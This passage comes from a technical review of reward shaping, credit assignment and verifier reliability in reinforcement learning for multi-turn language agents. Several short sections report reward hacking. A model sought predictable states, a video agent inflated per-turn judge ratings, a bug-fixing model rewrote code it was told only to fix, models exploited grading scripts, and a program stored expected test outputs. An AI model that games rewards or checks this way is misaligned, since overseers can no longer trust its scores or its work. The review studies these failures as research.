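The outcome can also reverse the sign of a turn's advantage. In the failed attempts that Modecrua and colleagues examined, calls that only read data had an intermediate advantage of about +0.05, but the outcome added about −0.87, so the trainer discouraged lookups that the task needed. To correct this, they sum the discounted rewards, including the outcome, then normalize, and then add the outcome advantage at 0.3 of its usual weight. On their recorded attempts, no type of turn then had an advantage with the wrong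 sign.

The same remedy would backfire in the shop example, changing the second attempt's account lookup from +1.15 to about −0.48, because the reward of 1 for the exchange outweighs the 0.1s once the trainer adds them together. Developers probably need to check the signs on recorded attempts before training, as Modecrua and colleagues did.

Readers also can't infer the rule from a method's name. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses "MT-GRPO" for a method that copies an episode's total reward to each of its turns before normalizing, so all the turns in an episode still share one advantage.

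### Bonuses that cancel out

Rewards for intermediate steps can change which behaviour scores highest, as the slide-making model's bonus for each successful call did. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this. It starts with a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state. If turn $k$ takes the environment from state $s_{k-1}$ to $s_k$, the bonus is

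$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})$$

A developer can reward intermediate steps by adding a bonus for moving from one state to another. One such bonus starts with a number, called a potential, that the developer assigns to each state. The bonus is the new state's potential, multiplied by the discount factor, minus the old state's potential. "Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other bonus for moving between states may change it unless the developer knows more about the task.

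To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^{k-1}F_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma^{k}\,\Phi(s_k) - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^{k}\,\Phi(s_k) = \gamma^{K}\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0)$$

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each shaping bonus subtracts the potential the previous one added, but no bonus follows the last turn to subtract the final potential. The sum of the bonuses therefore depends only on the potentials of the first and last states. The policy affects the final state but not the starting state, so for episodes that end, the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy requires a final potential of zero.

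In the shop, let the potential start at 0 and rise by 0.25 with each correct lookup. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), the bonuses look like this:

| Turn | Correct exchange: reward + bonus | Wrong replacement: reward + bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the account | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Retrieve the order | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Look up versions of the chair | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
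| Final call | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0** |

The totals are the same as without the bonuses. In general, with $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, the bonuses add $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every episode. All the attempts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so this is the same constant $c$ for each of them. It raises the group's mean by $c$ too, and

$$(r_i + c) - (\text{mean} + c) = r_i - \text{mean}$$

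The standard deviation doesn't change, so neither do the advantages. The bonuses therefore don't help a trainer that adds up each episode's rewards, however well the developer chose the potential, even when every attempt fails. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes the same about tasks that reward only reaching a goal, where all episodes that miss the goal have the same return if the final potential is zero.

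Shaping is known as a way to speed up learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several standard algorithms, it has the same effect as changing the initial estimates of each action's value. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so shaping cannot speed up its learning in this way.

The cancellation fails in two common situations. In the first, the bonus uses a discount below 1, but the trainer adds up the rewards without discounting. By a formula in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), the total then also includes $-(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the potentials along the way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the attempt that ordered the wrong replacement would lose 0.15, and the one that looked up the wrong customer would lose nothing, so the trainer would penalize progress. In the second, a turn limit stops an episode partway. The total then depends on where the attempt stopped, unless the developer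 sets the potential to zero at that point as well.

The bonuses do matter if the trainer credits turns separately. If each turn gets only its own reward and bonus, as in the table, the failed attempt gains credit for its three lookups and loses credit for the wrong exchange. With the reward-to-go, the bonuses from turn $k$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_{k-1})$, so the trainer subtracts the progress the attempt had already made. This can give odd results when the trainer compares turns across attempts. For example, in the attempt where the assistant looked up the wrong customer, its last message gets an advantage of +0.31 because the attempt had no progress to lose.

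### A small bonus that took over training

A bonus can dominate training even when its total over an episode is tiny. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, the model predicted what it would observe next, and a program rated the prediction from 0 to 1. The bonus was 0.1 times the change in that rating, so an episode's bonuses could total at most 0.1, while completing the task earned 10.

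The success rate fell to about zero in every ALFWorld run that kept both this bonus and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. The model had learned to stay in situations where it could predict everything, so its predictions became almost perfect.

When every attempt in a group fails, the bonuses account for most of the differences between the attempts' scores, and the division scales those differences up to full size even if the bonus is small. Wang tried bonus weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of training without the bonus.

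The trainer also normalized the reward for each step, using a pool of up to 200 step rewards from four attempts. Ups and downs that cancelled out over an episode therefore still affected the update. Ng and colleagues' guarantee didn't apply in any case, because the rating depended on the model's own predictions as well as the state of the environment.

### Crediting calls that make the answer easier to predict

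A useful potential has to measure how close each intermediate state is to success, and running the final check early often can't do that. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the required database change was complete after each turn in the shop. In 98% of attempts, all the progress came on a single turn, the final write, so the lookups received no credit.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure what the policy has found out instead. They train search agents on questions with known answers. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far, and the software records how probable that model finds the correct answer. If the answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and $S_k$ is the transcript after $k$ calls, the average log-probability is

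$$\ell_k = \frac{\log p(y_1 \mid S_k) + \log p(y_2 \mid S_k, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_n \mid S_k, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})}{n}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the frozen model gives a token after reading the transcript and the earlier tokens of the answer. A log-probability is at most zero, and it reaches zero when the model is certain of the answer. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\ell_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant (0.1 in training), and the credit for call $k$ is

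$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}$$

Halving the gap scores log 2, or 0.69, and widening it gives a negative score. Because the score is based on a ratio, the same gain in log-probability counts for more when the gap is already small. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, two calls produce almost identical gains, but the one that moves the log-probability from −5.12 to −1.57 scores 1.18, while the one that moves it from −10.66 to −7.11 scores 0.41.

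These credits have the form of potential-based bonuses with $\gamma = 1$, except that the final potential isn't zero. They add up to $\log(d_0/d_K)$, so repeating a search that finds nothing new doesn't increase the total.

In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the question asks for the former name of a database company. The policy's first five calls made little overall progress, but the sixth, a reworded search, returned the sentence "Errplane became InfluxData in 2015" and earned +5.44. In another example, the policy searched a page for "Pippa Middleton" and found a match, but the matching sentence was about the wrong wedding. That call scored −3.63, although a simple check for errors would have counted it as a success.

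A search often finds only the link to a page that the policy opens later, so TRACE averages each call's credit with those of the next two calls, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If a search earns 0.1 and the next two calls earn 2 and 0.1, the search gets 0.72. The averaged credits no longer cancel exactly, which Tao and colleagues accept in order to reward useful searches. Calls near the end also receive a share of the outcome advantage. The trainer multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. It doesn't normalize the credits within the group, which avoids the amplification in Wang's experiments. The credits still provide a signal when every attempt fails.

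Tao and colleagues trained two models with outcome rewards alone and with TRACE. BrowseComp-Plus tests long searches in a fixed collection of documents, and the average covers it and three tests on the open web:

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, average | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| 30 billion parameters, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
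| 30 billion parameters, average | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

TRACE beat GRPO on all four tests with both models, which is fairly convincing. The details of the design have weaker support because Tao and colleagues ran each variant only once. On BrowseComp-Plus, the smaller model scored 32.4 with plain differences in log-probability and 35.5 with the ratio. The longest look-ahead window they tried scored 28.9, below GRPO.

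The method needs a short, known answer. In the shop, the frozen model could perhaps score the item number in the correct exchange call, since that number is almost impossible to guess before the assistant looks up the versions of the chair. The method is harder to apply to a software repair because many different patches can be correct. It may also have a loophole, because the frozen model reads the policy's search queries along with the results. A lucky guess in a query might earn as much credit as a page that contains the answer.

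### Measuring progress in the workspace

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks whose intermediate states a program can check. For each task, its software generates a complete and correct hidden version of the data, such as a shop's customers, products and transactions. It then writes this data to files and damages them in known ways, for example by duplicating records. The policy has to repair the files and produce the required outputs. Because the software has the correct result of every stage, it can grade the policy's workspace after each turn.

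The grade is a potential between 0 and 1:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{v} w_v\,\tilde{c}_v(s)$$

Each $v$ is a stage of the work, such as loading the transactions, and the weights $w_v$ add up to 1. The score $\tilde{c}_v(s)$ is the lowest partial score among that stage and all the stages it depends on, so totals that look correct get no credit if the table behind them is wrong. The potential falls if the policy damages finished work, and it reaches 1 only when the final verifier would accept the workspace.

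The reward for a turn is the change in potential, multiplied by $\lambda = 0.25$. Over an episode, the rewards add up to

$$R = \text{pass} + \lambda\,\Phi(s_K)$$

where "pass" is 1 if the policy submits a correct result and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero. Otherwise, the bonuses would cancel and a group of failures would again produce no update. In a test of 24 groups of eight attempts, no attempt earned the final reward, but the potential differed within every group.

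Ng and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds if the final potential is kept. A passing attempt scores 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so any success still beats any failure. But a worse policy can have a higher average score. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures reach an average potential of 0.9, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures have a potential of 0. The first averages 0.33 and the second 0.25. Hu and colleagues calculated that this can happen only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

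Their trainer scores each turn by its undiscounted reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that turn onward, minus the group's average reward-to-go at the same turn. Turns that only read files leave the workspace unchanged and so receive no reward of their own, but the reward-to-go gives them credit for the progress that follows. TRACE, by contrast, can reward a useful read directly.

The trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of 18 long computing and mathematics tasks within five attempts, up from 17% before training, a gain of only two tasks. This matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but on single attempts the model succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 28% for the two larger models.

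Hu and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model with different rules on the same tasks:

| Training | Average graded score | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | – |
| Final reward only | 0.25 | 16.7 |
| Progress rewards, compared with one average for all turns | 0.28 | 10.9 |
| Progress rewards, compared with the average at the same turn | 0.29 | 9.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the progress measure. Comparing turns by position added only 0.01, which could easily be noise with so few tasks. The time saved is more striking. The trainer discards groups with identical scores and collects new ones, which presumably happened far less often once failed attempts could earn different scores.

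## Experiments on frequent and infrequent rewards

Kolavi and colleagues claim that rewards at every step train a model faster and more stably than a single reward at the end. Of seven relevant studies from 2025 and 2026, five score individual steps or turns. The other two compare different scores given once at the end. They also call this "sparse" versus "dense", but their results are about partial credit, not how often rewards are given.

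### One graded score in the shop

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in the newer version of the shop. For each of five random seeds, the untrained model made six attempts at each of eight tasks. Every training method then updated the policy once using the same 48 attempts, so luck in collecting the data can't explain differences between the methods.

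All the methods score an attempt once, at the end. Pass-or-fail scoring gives 1 or 0, and graded scoring gives the share of the required database changes that are correct. Most of the methods then give every turn the same advantage, as standard GRPO does. Two of them instead put the credit only on turns that brought the database closer to the correct state, or on the same number of random turns. If a correct chair exchange has an advantage of +1.73, it could end up like this:

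| Turn | Spread evenly | On the turn that made progress | On a random turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account | +1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieve the order | +1.73 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Look up versions of the chair | +1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange the chair | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0 |

After the update, the models attempted 19 new tasks, four times each. The results are the average share of required database fields that they got right:

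| Training | Share correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail, spread evenly | 0.484 |
| Graded, spread evenly | 0.563 |
| Graded with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), spread evenly | 0.560 |
| Graded, on turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Graded, on random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 |

A graded score given once worked best. Three levels did almost as well as a continuous scale, so the benefit seems to come from having any difference in scores among the attempts in a group. On average, 65% of groups had such a difference under pass-or-fail scoring, compared with 90% under graded scoring.

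Using turn-by-turn progress to assign credit made the result worse. The rate of complete success followed the same pattern: 40.3% when graded scores were spread evenly across turns, 36.7% without training, and 34.0% when credit went to the turns that made progress. Crediting random turns instead did not lower the results further, which suggests that the problem was crediting too few turns rather than the wrong ones.

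### How much of the work a check can see

Zhou and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call verifier information density:

$$V_d = \frac{k}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of steps that success depends on, and $k$ is the number of those steps whose correctness the check reveals. In the shop, success takes five to eight calls, but in almost all attempts progress is visible only at the final write. The density is therefore between 1/8 and 1/5. If the trainer credits only that turn, the lookups that made the write possible receive no credit.

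Running the check more often doesn't solve this, because a lookup leaves the database unchanged. Without a list of correct lookups or a model to judge them, reward density can't exceed the share of steps that change something. BFCL V3, a benchmark of function calls over several turns, checks the state after every turn, but this check can assess only about two of every five or six steps. With an 8-billion-parameter model and eight seeds, crediting just those steps lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points compared with spreading credit evenly across steps, while crediting random steps lowered it by 3.4 points.

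Zhou and colleagues put the density above which crediting only the revealed steps beats spreading credit evenly at about 0.8, but this figure comes from a simulation in which a tiny neural network chooses among ten actions on each of 12 turns. When they raised the density for the real 8-billion-parameter model by supplying the correct lookups, targeted credit still didn't beat spreading credit evenly. The general idea that targeted credit needs a high enough density is more convincing than the specific figure of 0.8.

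Even spreading also gives out more total credit than the other methods, which makes the comparison unequal. In the chair exchange, it gives each of the four turns +1.73, or 6.92 in total, while the other methods give out only 1.73. In the shop experiment, a cap on the size of each update evened this out. A later experiment with ToolACE-2-8B, a model specialized in tool use, measured the effect of the larger total over 20 seeds. Putting all the credit on one turn did 8.1 percentage points worse than standard even spreading, and 4.8 points worse than a version that divided the same total evenly among the turns. The number of turns that received credit therefore explains roughly 60% of the gap, and the larger total explains the rest. Dividing the total among all the tool calls, and leaving out turns without one, removed the 4.8-point deficit.

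That is fairly strong evidence against concentrating credit. The evidence for graded scores is weaker, because it rests on five seeds and a noisy test. When Zhou and colleagues tested four of the trained models again, the scores changed by between −0.042 and +0.159. The average change was +0.07, almost as large as the 0.079 gap between graded and pass-or-fail scoring. They reduce this problem by testing competing models in the same batch, and their 95% interval for the gap is 0.009 to 0.149. Graded scoring probably helped, but the evidence is weaker for their other finding, that pass-or-fail training left the model worse than no training.

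A single update also can't show whether training is stable. Pass-or-fail scoring might catch up over a hundred updates, or either method might collapse.

### Rewarding calls by intuition

Modecrua and colleagues did add a reward for each turn. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, to handle airline bookings in the benchmark that also includes the shop. Their first set of rewards looks sensible:

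| Type of turn | Reward |
|---|---|
| Call that exactly matches the reference solution | 1 |
| Call that partly matches it | 0.5 to 0.99 |
| Lookup | 0.3 |
| Other change to the database | 0.1 |
| Message without a call | 0 |
| Error | −0.1 |
| Repeated call | −0.2 |

They tested each model on 50 new tasks, four times each:

| Training | Steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 480 | 54.0% |
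| MT-GRPO, outcome reward | 60 | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO, intuitive rewards per turn | 187 | 54.0% |
| Intuitive rewards, revised advantage formula | 251 | 56.5% |
| Calibrated rewards, revised advantage formula | – | 69.5% |

MT-GRPO is the rule that normalizes the scores at each turn separately and then adds the outcome.

The intuitive rewards had two faults. First, they gave points for actions that had little to do with success. Lookups earned points although they were about equally common in successful and failed attempts (50.1% and 50.0%), and so did database changes that didn't match the reference, 98.5% of which came from failures. Second, when the rewards were converted to advantages, the outcome reversed the sign for lookups and for calls that partly matched the reference. The average advantage of the partly matching calls went from +0.11 to −0.11.

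To fix both faults, Modecrua and colleagues calibrate the rewards on recorded attempts:

1. Collect attempts from the current policy. They used 5,952.
2. Sort the calls into types, such as lookups and exact matches.
3. Measure how strongly the presence of each type correlates with success.
4. Set each type's reward in proportion to that correlation, or to zero if the correlation is weak.
5. Compute the resulting advantages and check that each type has the intended sign. If not, adjust and repeat.

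Two or three rounds were enough. The reward for a lookup fell from 0.3 to 0, and the reward for an unmatched change fell from 0.1 to −0.1.

Lookups can be necessary yet get a reward of zero, because a step that appears in every attempt can't distinguish successes from failures. They can still get credit through the outcome, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues recommend.

### What the 14-point gap measures

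The drop from 68% to 54% isn't strong evidence against rewards for each turn, because Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of it, or ten points, to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the run with outcome rewards. They attribute another 25% to the way intuitive rewards spread the update over calls that don't affect success, and only 5%, less than one point, to advantages with the wrong sign. This breakdown is uncertain, since they don't report a run with the intuitive rewards and the higher learning rate.

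The two runs with outcome rewards also differ by 14 points. Without intermediate rewards, MT-GRPO reduces to plain GRPO, so the reward and the advantages should have been the same in both runs. The difference must come from something else, perhaps because one run trained for 480 steps and the other for 60. The better run may also have included some reward for correct calls, since the analysis of its turns is hard to follow otherwise. If settings unrelated to reward frequency can change the result by 14 points, the comparison between outcome and per-turn rewards is weak evidence.

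Outcome rewards and calibrated ones also performed similarly. The improvement from 68.0% to 69.5% is three more successes in 200 conversations.

Training a second model, with 4 billion parameters, did not appear stable with any of the three types of reward. Outcome rewards raised its success rate slightly, from 63.8% to 64.6%, but performance fell significantly after step 70. Intuitive rewards lowered the success rate to 57.3%. With calibrated rewards, it was between 59.1% and 66.7%.

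### Changing the frequency in a text game

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) comes closest to testing reward frequency directly. It uses TextWorld, which generates text adventures where the player types commands such as "open box". The software can reward the player only for finishing the quest or also for intermediate steps. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 episodes at each of three reward frequencies, with two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, uses a second model. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) works without one, comparing each attempt with the average of the others.

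The untrained model won 29% of 100 test games. After training, the results were:

| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

Both RLOO and PPO did much better with the most frequent rewards than with the least frequent. At the middle frequency, RLOO already showed all of this improvement, while PPO showed none.

RLOO's results are easy to explain if it compares attempts by their total scores, as it usually does. Rewards for intermediate steps then act as partial credit, and once the totals differ, splitting the rewards into smaller pieces adds little. PPO can also use the timing of rewards, because its second model learns to predict future reward at each point, but this doesn't explain why a reward every three steps was worse than one every ten.

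The 12-point drop from 41% to 29% may be noise. With 100 test games, each success rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the drop is less than two standard errors of the difference. Wang and Ammanabrolu report one result per setting, and a repeated training run could differ by more than that. The gains of 17 and 20 points between the least and most frequent rewards are easier to believe.

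TextWorld is also well suited to intermediate rewards because the software generates each quest together with its solution, so an intermediate reward probably marks real progress. Such a reward would be much harder to write for a task in which a customer changes their mind halfway through an exchange.

### How much faster?

Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that frequent rewards accelerate training, but their table gives success rates after training, not how long it took to reach them. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring speed. It compares outcome rewards with rewards that also include at least three checkable signals during the episode. Adding these signals had the same effect as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts at each task.

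Additional attempts at the same task were the least useful kind of data, helping less than new tasks or new environments. He and colleagues measure loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate. In their main experiment, the part of the loss that depends on the number of attempts per task, $D$, falls in proportion to $D^{-0.11}$. Multiplying $D$ by 1.4 reduces that part by 4%, and multiplying it by 2.1 reduces it by 8%. The extra signals didn't change how quickly the model improved with new tasks or new environments. So frequent rewards may well speed up training, though by less than you would expect from the multiplier.

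### Larger groups instead of more scores

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that outcome rewards can be enough for long tasks, and that developers often give up on them because their groups of attempts at each task are too small. They trained Qwen3-14B in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which the model completes tasks by writing and running Python code. Attempts averaged 42.5 turns. The reward was 1 if the final state passed every test and 0 otherwise. After 90 updates on 90 training tasks, the model completed 79.5% of 168 new tasks, up from 22.8%.

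If the model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure, compared with 81% of groups of 32. For a hard task, the group size needed to reach a target probability $q$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the success rate. A target of 80% at a 5% success rate gives 31.4, or 32 attempts.

Larger groups also make the update less dependent on one lucky attempt. At a success rate of 5%, about 83% of mixed groups of eight contain only one success, which then dominates the update. Among mixed groups of 32, about 40% do.

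Pu and colleagues retrained the model several times with one setting changed:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full method, pass or fail, groups of 32 | 79.5% |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | 77.7% |
| Without the hardest training tasks | 73.5% |
| Without the penalty for drifting from the original model | 72.5% |
| Groups of eight | 63.1% |
| Two updates on half a batch each instead of one on the whole batch | 62.1% |

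They call the second version "dense", but it also gives one score per episode. It made almost no difference, and they treat the 1.8-point gap as suggestive at most. Partial credit clearly helped in the shop experiment, but Zhou and colleagues used groups of six and a single update. With groups of 32, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten updates, so partial credit could add little. The obvious missing experiment is partial credit in groups of eight, where it should help if Pu and colleagues are right.

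The benefit of larger groups is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the version with groups of eight trained on a quarter as many attempts. Each version also had only one run. The approach requires a lot of compute (the main run used 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours) and a model that sometimes succeeds. At a success rate of 0.1%, only about 3% of groups of 32 would contain a success, and partial credit or intermediate rewards would look much more attractive.

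### Instability that the reward didn't cause

The table also bears on the claim about stability, since the changes that did most harm left the reward alone. Without the penalty for drift, the model learned normally until about step 70. Its outputs then became much less varied, and its success rate on a separate set of development tasks levelled off at 81.6%, compared with 87.3% for the full method. The version with two smaller updates lost variety to the same degree. (It differs from the main run in several ways, including the number of updates, so the exact cause isn't clear.)

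Unreliable servers made a bigger difference than the gap between the least and most frequent rewards in TextWorld. Similar runs got stuck at around 47% before Pu and colleagues isolated episodes from one another and excluded those that failed because of a server fault. Comparable runs reached 73–74% afterwards. A developer who compares two reward designs on an unreliable server could easily mistake a difference in crashes for a difference in learning.

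### A model judge on every turn

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The model can view frames, analyse audio and run editing software over up to 100 turns. The four kinds of task are choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and Fine Cut, a final stage in which the model adds dialogue, music and transitions. A program scores the first two using the real trailer. The score for trimming combines a program's score based on the real trailer with a model judge's ratings, and the score for Fine Cut comes from the judge alone.

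One run used only this outcome score. In the others, a second judge also rated each turn as +1, 0 or −1, and the trainer combined the two:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{turn}}$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage, which every turn shares. The second compares the rating of turn $t$ with the ratings at the same position in other attempts. The weight $\lambda$ either stayed at 0.5 throughout, or stayed at 0.5 for the first 20 updates and then decreased, reaching zero at update 30. Each run lasted 50 updates.

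| Training | All tasks | Choosing shots | Fine Cut | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Turn ratings, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Turn ratings, decaying weight | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the model went on gathering evidence until it hit a limit on turns or text, often before it had delivered anything. Its score for choosing shots dropped to 0.482, about what it would get by choosing every shot (0.478). After update 30, the turn ratings kept rising while the outcome score fell.

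The judge's instructions help explain this behaviour. A turn earns +1 if it produces new, relevant information, and there is nearly always another frame to look at. A turn earns −1 for repetition only if the model runs the same command three times in a row with the same result, so slightly different inspections escape the penalty. Under similar rules, the shop assistant could earn credit for every informative lookup and run out of turns before making the exchange. Inspecting frames is useful in moderation, unlike the slide-making model's repeated calls, which accomplished nothing.

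### Why the decaying weight helped

Viewing more frames probably helped the model early in training. Even with outcome rewards alone, it learned to view 84 images per attempt instead of 32. The decaying weight kept this early guidance and then removed the incentive to view too many. The resulting model viewed about 130 images per attempt but usually completed the task.

Almost all of its improvement over outcome rewards came from Fine Cut, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. On the other three kinds of task, the averages were nearly equal (0.568 and 0.559). Fine Cut has the longest episodes, and its attempts mix good and bad turns. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns positive and 36% negative. On the other tasks, it rated at least 43% positive and at most 12% negative. A single advantage for the whole attempt reinforces or discourages good and bad turns alike,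 so rating each turn separately can correct more errors on Fine Cut.

This explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues obtained the ratings from the same judge that provided the rewards. They also trained each version only once and chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight version go wrong. The best time to reduce it could differ for another task. Since a model judge gives the whole Fine Cut score in both training and testing, part of the gain might come from learning to produce what that judge scores highly.

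### Using step scores only to explore

Reducing the weight of a flawed step score is one way to keep it from dominating training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, instead use step scores only to find promising attempts. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, they used a small model trained to predict how much each step contributes to the outcome. When they trained a policy on these predictions alone, its success rate rose and then fell while the predicted reward kept rising.

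The GRPO trainer added up the predictions for each attempt, so their timing can't have caused the failure. The total was a poor indicator of success once the policy had learned to raise it.

In this method, a copy of the policy trains on the predicted rewards for three updates and then attempts the tasks. The software replaces the predicted rewards with the real outcomes and mixes the best of these attempts with the policy's own at a ratio of two to 14, so the policy itself learns only from real outcomes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from 65.1% under plain GRPO to 70.6%, averaged over three seeds. The standard deviations were 5.9 and 4.3 points, so the gain is uncertain.

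The predicted rewards seem to have led the copy to useful behaviour that the policy rarely tried by itself. The extra attempts needed to train the copy don't seem to explain the gain, because the success rate was 64.1% when Liu and colleagues trained the copy on outcome rewards instead.

### Why the results differ

Differences in how often the outcome score already distinguishes the attempts in a group explain much of the disagreement. Graded scores helped in the shop, where a third of the groups had no differences under pass-or-fail scoring. They made little difference in AppWorld, where large groups had solved that problem. Before designing new rewards, developers can log the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same score. Partial credit adds little if that share is small. If most groups are like this, a graded score at the end is a safer first step than scoring every turn,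 because nobody has to decide what each turn is worth.

Scores for individual turns also have to predict success, and keep predicting it as the policy changes. TextWorld's rewards probably did, since they follow the solution to the quest, but the airline rewards for lookups never predicted success. The video judge's ratings were useful at first but became misleading when the model learned to earn high ratings. Rewards calibrated on early attempts, as the airline rewards were, could become outdated in the same way. If the developer records ratings and outcomes separately, a rise in ratings while outcomes get worse is a clear warning.

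Accurate information about progress could still do harm in the shop because of how credit was spread across turns. The database correctly showed which turn had made progress, but crediting that turn alone took credit away from the lookups it depended on. The video trainer avoided this by adding the turn ratings to an outcome advantage that every turn shared. TRACE similarly adds its credits for individual calls to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Adding information about turns to the outcome seems safer than using it to choose which turns receive credit for the outcome.

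These experiments suggest that frequent rewards can speed up training if they mark real progress, but they give little support to the claim that frequent rewards make training more stable. In the video study, the run that kept rewarding every turn was the least stable. In the airline study, both outcome rewards and rewards for each turn could leave a model worse than before training.

None of the studies isolates the effect of reward timing. Even in TextWorld, more frequent rewards also meant partial credit for unfinished quests. A cleaner experiment would use PPO in two runs that award the same points for the same steps, with one run delivering the points as they are earned and the other delivering only the total at the end. Using several seeds would show whether a result like the 29% in the middle setting was due to chance.

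## Rewards checked by a program

The experiments on reward frequency mostly did not test whether the final score was correct. In the shop and in AppWorld, that score was a verifiable reward, meaning that a program called a verifier computed it. Despite the name, a verifier can reject good work and accept bad work, and some of these mistakes harm training far more than others.

### What the program compares

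In mathematics, the program extracts the final answer from the policy's response, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the answer key, ignoring the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that these answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as "0.5" when the key says "1/2". At least 99% of the mathematical answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86–93% of correct mathematical answers and 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key.

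For code, the checking program runs tests, which tend to err in the other direction and accept wrong programs because they miss bugs. MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, has three tests per problem. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests accept 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejects. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set also rejects some correct programs.

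A program can also pass every test and still not be what the user asked for. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs and rewarded it for passing the tests. Their prompt told the model to correct the code and not rewrite everything from scratch, but the model learned to rewrite everything anyway.

For tool use, the program usually checks the final state or the tool calls. It can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. For example, if two chairs are equally cheap and the answer key lists only one, the shop's scorer rejects a valid exchange for the other. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of scripts that grade tool use, in which 13 leading models exploited the scripts at rates from 0% to 22.3%. They found no study of how such errors affect agent training, so most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, mathematics and short programs.

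### Deterministic, correct and hard to exploit

People often treat these three properties as one. A scorer is deterministic if it always gives the same work the same score. It is correct if the score matches what the developer wanted, and hard to exploit if the policy can't learn to raise the score without doing the task. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list:

| Scorer | Deterministic | Correct | Hard to exploit |
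|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed tests | Yes | No, they miss some bugs | No, a program can store the three expected outputs |
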